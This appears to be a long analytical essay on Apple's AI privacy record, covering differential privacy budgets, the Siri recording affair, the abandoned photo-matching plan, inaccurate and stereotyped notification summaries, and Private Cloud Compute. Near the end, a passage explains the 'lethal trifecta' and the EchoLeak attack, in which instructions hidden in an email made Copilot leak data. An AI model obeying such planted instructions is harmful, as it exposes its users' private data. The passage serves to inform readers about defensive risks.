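For *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues decompiled the Mac's privacy software, traced it as it ran, changed its settings and inspected the reports it prepared for Apple. They found that each item had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is respectable, but the daily allowances for Apple's first four uses (new words, emoji, links into apps and search hints) added up to 16. Links into apps accounted for 10 of that and didn't yet work on the Mac, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On the iPhone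 software of the time, it was 14. The allowance grew every day and unused amounts carried over, so there was no lifetime limit. An epsilon of 16 guarantees very little privacy, because it allows the odds to shift by a factor of almost nine million.

Apple disputed the analysis, telling *Wired* that September that the researchers had added together different kinds of data as if someone could combine them to study one person. Apple said it didn't combine them or build profiles over time, and that it discarded IP addresses. This is a fair point about the practical risk, since the sum describes the worst case. But users would still have to trust Apple not to link their reports, and the noise was supposed to make such trust unnecessary. Apple later published its settings, which included an epsilon of 4 for emoji and a limit of one emoji report a day. In its paper on the system, Apple said the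 system had reached hundreds of millions of users.

Language models posed a new problem, because noisy counts work for emoji but not for whole emails. In April 2025 Apple described a way round it:

1. A language model writes a large set of synthetic emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without seeing anyone's real email.
2. Apple turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as its language, topic and length.
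3. Apple sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
4. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic one that is closest.
5. The device sends back a noisy signal of which one it chose.
6. Apple counts the most popular choices and uses them to train or test its models. It may first write variations, with football instead of tennis, say, and run another round.

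Genmoji are custom emoji that people create by describing them. Apple polls devices about fragments of those descriptions and sets the noise in their replies so that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

This is some of the best evidence for Cook's claim in Brussels that developers who make the effort can do without personal profiles. Apple learns what people write about while their emails stay on the device. But Apple gave no epsilon for the method, so outsiders can't tell how much one signal reveals. That omission is hard to excuse after the 2017 episode. Apple also didn't say how much the summaries improved. Its 2026 request to train on users' Siri interactions suggests that the method did not meet all of Apple's needs.

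### The Siri recordings

In January 2019 Apple put up a billboard in Las Vegas that read "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone." In July the *Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings to grade the assistant's performance. Apple had not told users plainly that people might listen. One contractor told the paper that they regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had switched on by mistake. Apple replied that its reviewers heard less than 1 per cent of each day's requests and could not see the user's Apple ID.

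Apple suspended the programme and apologised in August. It stopped keeping recordings by default, asked users to opt in to sharing them, and said that only its own employees would listen. It kept using computer-generated transcripts. In 2021 it moved Siri's speech recognition onto newer iPhones, so the audio no longer went to a server by default. In a settlement made public in January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to end an American class action over accidental recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

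The affair supports the on-device argument because the contractors could hear only what had left the phone. Apple's 2019 changes were promises about how it would handle recordings, and only the 2021 change made most of the recordings unnecessary.

### The photo-matching plan

Apple's next difficulty came from a plan, announced in August 2021, for software on the phone that would have searched for known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compute a code for each photo that stayed the same if someone resized the image, compare it with a list of codes supplied by child-protection organisations, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could read the results only after about 30 matches, when an employee would check the images and report the account. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

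Apple argued that checking photos on the phone was more private than searching everyone's photos on a server, as other companies did. It had a point, since it would learn nothing about people whose photos didn't match. Critics replied that the phone would be searching its owner's photos for someone else, and that a government could demand that Apple add political images to the list of images to search for. Apple said it would refuse. Within weeks, researchers had extracted a version of the matching software from an existing iPhone release and made harmless images that produced the same code as unrelated ones. Apple said that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches.

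Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also announced an option to encrypt iCloud photos and backups so that Apple can't read them. It kept a separate feature that blurs nude images in children's messages, which runs on the phone and does not notify Apple. In 2023 Apple told a campaign group that scanning private photos would give data thieves new openings and could lead to wider surveillance, much as its critics had argued. But victims of abuse sued Apple in December 2024, saying that dropping the plan had allowed images of them to keep circulating.

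Both features analyse photos on the phone, but only the abandoned one could have reported the owner. The slogan "on-device" therefore doesn't establish that a feature is private. Privacy depends on what leaves the device, including any conclusions that software has drawn from the data.

### False news summaries

Apple's notification summaries contained errors that had nothing to do with privacy. In December 2024 Apple Intelligence produced a summary of BBC alerts that falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to switch the feature off, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Willison (2024) described a similar mistake, in which a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu,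 became "Netanyahu arrested". Willison understood that Apple's 3-billion-parameter model had written both summaries on the device, and concluded that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review.

Apple could not have people review summaries of private messages without giving up the privacy that on-device processing provides. But news headlines are public, and Apple could have let publishers write or approve the summaries. Gizmodo's *Apple’s Notifications Summaries Were So Bad It’s Just Turning Them Off* (2025) reported that in January 2025 Apple turned off summaries for news apps in a test version of its software and put the remaining summaries in italics. Gotechtor's *Apple Quietly Fixed a Feature That Sparked Outrage to Avoid Legal Backlash* reported that news summaries returned later that year in test versions of iOS 26, this time with a warning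 that they might change a headline's meaning.

*On-Device Foundational Biases*, an audit published by AI Forensics in February 2026, found problems that a warning about headlines doesn't address. It tested Apple's model on 200 invented news stories, each in four versions that differed in the main character's stated ethnicity. The model's 8,000 summaries mentioned that ethnicity 53 per cent of the time when the character was white, 64 per cent when Black, 86 per cent when Hispanic and 89 per cent when Asian, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

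AI Forensics also wrote more than 70,000 short texts about two people with different jobs, each containing a pronoun that could refer to either person. The model chose one person as the pronoun's referent in 77 per cent of its summaries, and two-thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other ambiguous scenarios, it invented a link 15 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of those links matched a stereotype. One text said that one of two clients had tested positive, and the summary assigned the result to the gay client.

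AppleInsider objected that real messages may rarely be so ambiguous, and AI Forensics acknowledged that its texts were artificial. That is a good reason not to treat 77 per cent as an error rate for everyday messages, but it is a weaker objection to the ethnicity results, because those stories stated everyone's ethnicity. The small size of Apple's model doesn't fully explain its errors, since Google's Gemma3-1B, with a third of the parameters, invented links in only 6 per cent of the same scenarios. The audit predates Apple's 2026 models, which may do better.

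On-device processing helps keep data confidential by limiting who can see it. It doesn't by itself make the AI more accurate, and it can make it less accurate by limiting the size of the model. It doesn't make the AI fairer either, and unfair summaries are harder to find when they stay on people's phones. AI Forensics could run its tests because Apple lets developers call the model directly.

Running AI on the device has mixed effects on misuse. A thief has to attack phones one at a time because there is no central store of messages. But Apple can't see when someone uses the model to write scam messages, so the built-in safety checks are the only safeguard. Instructions hidden in an email can also mislead an assistant on a phone just as they can in a data centre.

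## Does the argument still hold when Apple uses data centres and trains on user data?

On-device processing works only for models that fit on the device, and the most capable ones are far too large. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple derived its largest new model from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters. Even at 2 bits per weight, the compression Apple used for its small phone model, that many parameters would need 300 gigabytes, more than the storage of a basic iPhone 17. So an iPhone can identify the most important notifications on its own, but it sends descriptions of the pictures people request from Image Playground, Apple's image generator, to a server.

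When Apple uses data centres, the first premise of the on-device argument fails, because Apple's servers receive the data. Apple can't solve this with the end-to-end encryption it uses for iMessage, since a model has to read a request to answer it. Ways of computing on encrypted data exist, but the security firm Trail of Bits judged in its review *PCC* (2024) that they did not yet scale to large language models. Apple therefore made a weaker promise, that its servers would handle the data but nobody at Apple would be able to see or keep it.

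### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* set out five requirements:

- **Stateless computation.** A server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards, even in logs.
- **Enforceable guarantees.** Hardware and software must enforce the promise, so that it doesn't depend on staff following a policy.
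- **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's engineers must have no way around the protections, even during an outage. Ordinary cloud services let administrators log in to a live server, and so can a criminal who steals their passwords.
- **Non-targetability.** An attacker must not be able to go after one chosen person without attacking the whole system, which people are more likely to notice.
- **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the servers really run it.

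Suppose an iPhone decides that a request needs a larger model. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The phone packages the prompt and specifies which model it wants. It attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is valid without showing who sent it.
2. Another company's relay passes the traffic on and hides the phone's IP address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across servers, offers the phone a small group of them. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a chosen person towards a server that an attacker controls.
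4. Each server proves which software it is running, a step known as attestation. The proof contains a digital fingerprint of the server's code, and the phone looks for that fingerprint in a public log. Apple can add to the log but can't secretly edit it. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone won't use the server.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can open it. The relay and the load balancer cannot.
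6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer securely.
7. The server deletes the data. It also recycles the memory it used and changes its storage keys at every restart, so anything it saved by mistake becomes unreadable.

The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of measurements can leave them. Apple may still record a request's approximate size, the feature involved and the time it took, but not its content.

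### What outsiders can check

Attestation proves which software a server is running, but not that the software is safe. Apple relies partly on outside researchers to check its safety. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* invited anyone to download the server software, run it in a simulated server on a Mac, modify it and look for leaks. Apple also published a security guide and the source code of some key components, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Users can export a list of the requests their devices have sent to PCC.

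Apple discloses far more than cloud services usually do, but researchers get most of the software only as compiled code, which is harder to read than source code. Apple can also take up to 90 days to publish a version after entering it in the log. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders saw it, although Apple could not remove the evidence afterwards. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that consumers often can't inspect code themselves, but that publishing it "at least facilitates external validation".

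Outsiders have found at least one serious flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Amir (2026) reports in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* that Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security firm Sentry, for a flaw that let an attacker write files with full system privileges and redirect operating data. The $150,000 payment suggests the bounty programme worked as intended, but the flaw also shows that a server can pass attestation while running vulnerable software.

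Apple also commissions an independent audit. According to Apple's public summary, it examines the controls over "provisioning", the process of checking and certifying servers before they may handle requests. The 2026 audit found that these controls worked over the year to 30 April 2026. It did not assess Apple's AI services, and the period it covered ended before Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres.

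### Google's models and data centres

In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google (2026) announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple would base its next foundation models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. They said Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". Later that month Cook told CNBC, "We're not changing our privacy rules." He said the architecture was the same, "on device plus Private Cloud Compute". He also said Apple would not release the details of the deal, according to AppleInsider.

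In January, PCC still ran on Apple's own servers. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning and tasks that require the AI to use tools, would run on Google Cloud. Cook's assurance remained literally true, because Apple kept the five requirements and the name. But if "the same architecture" meant Apple's chips in Apple's servers, the assurance was no longer true within five months.

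Apple tells people about the change. In July, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that iPhones had begun asking permission for features that use Google's servers.

The new servers contain Nvidia graphics chips and Intel processors, so Apple can't rely on its own hardware to protect the data. It instead uses confidential computing, in which the chips keep data encrypted and isolated from the server's operator while they process it. The design also includes Google's Titan security chip.

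Apple added two safeguards against tampering. It keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to slip in a rogue server. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation to rely on at least two "roots of trust", or security foundations, from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat more than one vendor's security.

Google runs the data centres, but Apple kept control of the software, and its devices reject any server running code that Apple has not approved. InfoQ (2026) describes the arrangement as an expansion rather than a migration, since Apple's own servers continue to operate. It also reports that the companies have not disclosed the price, the capacity or the Google regions involved.

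The Google part of PCC began as a preview without its full protections, which Apple said it would phase in over the summer. Apple also promised to give researchers the software, tools and access to live servers, as it had for the original system, and to publish an updated security guide later in 2026. Apple had designed PCC so that people would not have to take its word, but Scientific American wrote in June that the security of the new arrangement would rest largely on Apple's word until outsiders could inspect it. In July, InfoQ still described the guide and the expanded research documentation as plans. Apple released Siri AI to the public on 14 September, and it remains unclear whether the company has since delivered everything it promised.

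### Physical attacks and the older Siri servers

Confidential computing is vulnerable to people with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which fairly cheap equipment attached to a server's memory exposed secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems. With such keys, an attacker can forge attestations and make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers showed that the problem could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. Other teams had published similar attacks on older hardware shortly before. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks.

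Apple says it does not "rely solely on confidential computing" to stop people with privileged access to a machine. That is sensible, and the second root of trust and the ledger should make a forged server much harder to introduce. Because of how PCC routes requests, an attacker who controlled one genuine server would get a small, unpredictable share of them rather than those of a chosen person. These measures make an attack more difficult and easier to detect, but not impossible. Requests that stay on the device avoid this risk.

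Some Siri traffic never went through PCC. In August 2025 Yoav Magid of Lumia Security reported that when people dictated WhatsApp messages through Siri, their phones sent the text to Apple's older Siri servers. When someone asked about the weather, the phone also sent Apple a list of the weather apps installed on it. Apple told Lumia that this was not a privacy problem with Apple Intelligence, and attributed it to SiriKit, the older system that connects Siri to other companies' apps. That distinction may be correct, but people using Siri can't easily tell which system is handling their request.

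Apple's current terms, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (26 October 2026), confirm that PCC covers only part of what Siri does. Under these terms, Siri may send Apple the names of contacts, installed apps and people labelled in photos. Apple also stores search requests and uses them to improve its products unless the user turns this off. Apple says it links the contextual data to a random identifier, not to the person's Apple account, and never sells it.

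### How much Siri AI can reach

Siri AI raises a different problem, which better servers would not solve. The assistant must be able to read a great deal of the user's data to do tasks like the one Apple demonstrated in June, when Siri planned a party for a football match. It looked up the schedule, suggested a menu, searched the presenter's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, and drafted an invitation to a group chat.

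Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, grants in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that the new Siri is far more powerful and arguably more useful, but writes that this "comes at the cost of deeper access". Apple has also merged Siri with Spotlight, the iPhone's search tool, so people who only want to find an app now invoke Siri. Users can limit what Siri can access, though this takes some effort. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes a user who complained that iOS 27 had removed the single switch for turning off all Apple Intelligence features.

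The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out. Siri AI can do all three. Scientific American gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. Instructions hidden in an email could make Copilot leak data when its user later asked about something else, even if the user had clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. A similar attack on Siri AI would not need to break PCC's encryption, because the assistant already has permission to read the data.

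### Training on Siri conversations

Apple can't gather training data through Private Cloud Compute (PCC) if the system doesn't keep any requests. Trail of Bits noted in 2024 that PCC could not remain stateless if Apple used it for training. To learn from people's requests, Apple has to collect them another way.

For a long time Apple said it didn't train its foundation models on user data. In a summary of its training data dated 1 January, Apple (2026) stated that it "does not use our users’ private personal data or user interactions" to train them. It listed its sources as public web pages, licensed and purchased data, user studies and synthetic data. Apple made the same promise on its page about its web crawler.

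Since 14 September, people who turn on Siri AI have been asked to share data with Apple. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, reports that the request is to let Apple collect and use their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to help improve "foundation models and Siri". They can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now".

The main change is in what Apple may do with the data, because an older opt-in, introduced after the 2019 controversy over Siri recordings, already covered most of the same data. Under *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, Apple may store audio, transcripts, Siri's replies and the links people open from its answers for up to two years, or longer if someone has reviewed them. Apple could already use transcripts to fine-tune Siri, search and speech recognition, but that document doesn't mention foundation models.

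Miller stresses that the type of data has not changed, which is true but a little too reassuring. Siri now has its own app for chatbot-style conversations, and under Apple's October terms, the data it collects from people who opt in includes the history of those conversations. People may tell a chatbot about a divorce or an illness that they would not have mentioned to an assistant they used for setting timers.

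Under the older opt-in, reviewers may read a sample of requests and see related details, such as the names of contacts. Only Apple employees may listen to the audio, but that rule doesn't specify who may read the transcripts. Tsai quotes an AppleInsider article saying that the new terms refer to "review personnel" without making clear whether they work for Apple or a contractor.

Apple has revised some of its privacy pages, and its main Siri terms now mention the new setting. The page on the older opt-in still has the same October date and doesn't mention foundation models. It is unclear whether Apple has corrected its two unqualified statements that it doesn't train those models on user interactions. If it hasn't, it should, because they are no longer true of people who opt in.

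AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) calls the request a reversal and concludes that Apple "realistically needs customer data" to make Siri AI work well. The German technology site Heise called it a "backflip". Apple's defenders point to consent, since the setting is off unless the user turns it on. AppleInsider's *How to make sure that Apple won't use your Siri AI data* explains how to withdraw permission later.

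Apple's request to train on user data is a reversal, but a fairly considerate one. Apple asks first and in plain language, whereas OpenAI and Google have trained on consumers' chats by default and left people to opt out. The request doesn't quite fit Cook's description of "laziness", since he was talking about huge personal profiles and Apple attaches the data to an identifier that changes several times an hour. But it weakens his broader claim that diligent developers can build equally good AI without people's data.

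Consent also has limits. Someone who withdraws consent can stop future collection but can't easily remove what a trained model has already learned from their data. A person who dictates a message about a friend's illness can consent only for themselves.

### Did privacy slow Apple's AI?

MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported that Apple's focus on privacy had made it hard to gather enough training data. This is plausible, because a company that can read its chatbot's conversations can see which answers failed and train on them, while Apple had to use substitutes such as synthetic emails.

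But Apple also had problems that more user data would not have fixed. The *New York Times* reported in April 2025 that Apple's finance chief had cut a planned increase in spending on AI chips by more than half. That June, Craig Federighi said that Apple had delayed its improved Siri because the first version's architecture could not reach the quality customers expected.

Apple then caught up partly by licensing Google's Gemini, months before it asked its own users for training data. This could support Cook's argument, since Siri improved without those users' conversations. But Google has used people's chats to improve its models, so Apple may have benefited from the kind of data collection it had avoided.

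Anthropic is a cleaner comparison. It built some of the best language models of 2024 and early 2025 while generally not training on consumers' chats without their permission, so a company can limit its use of personal data in this way and still build strong AI. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users to let it train on their conversations, with the setting switched on by default. It evidently thought the data was still worth having.
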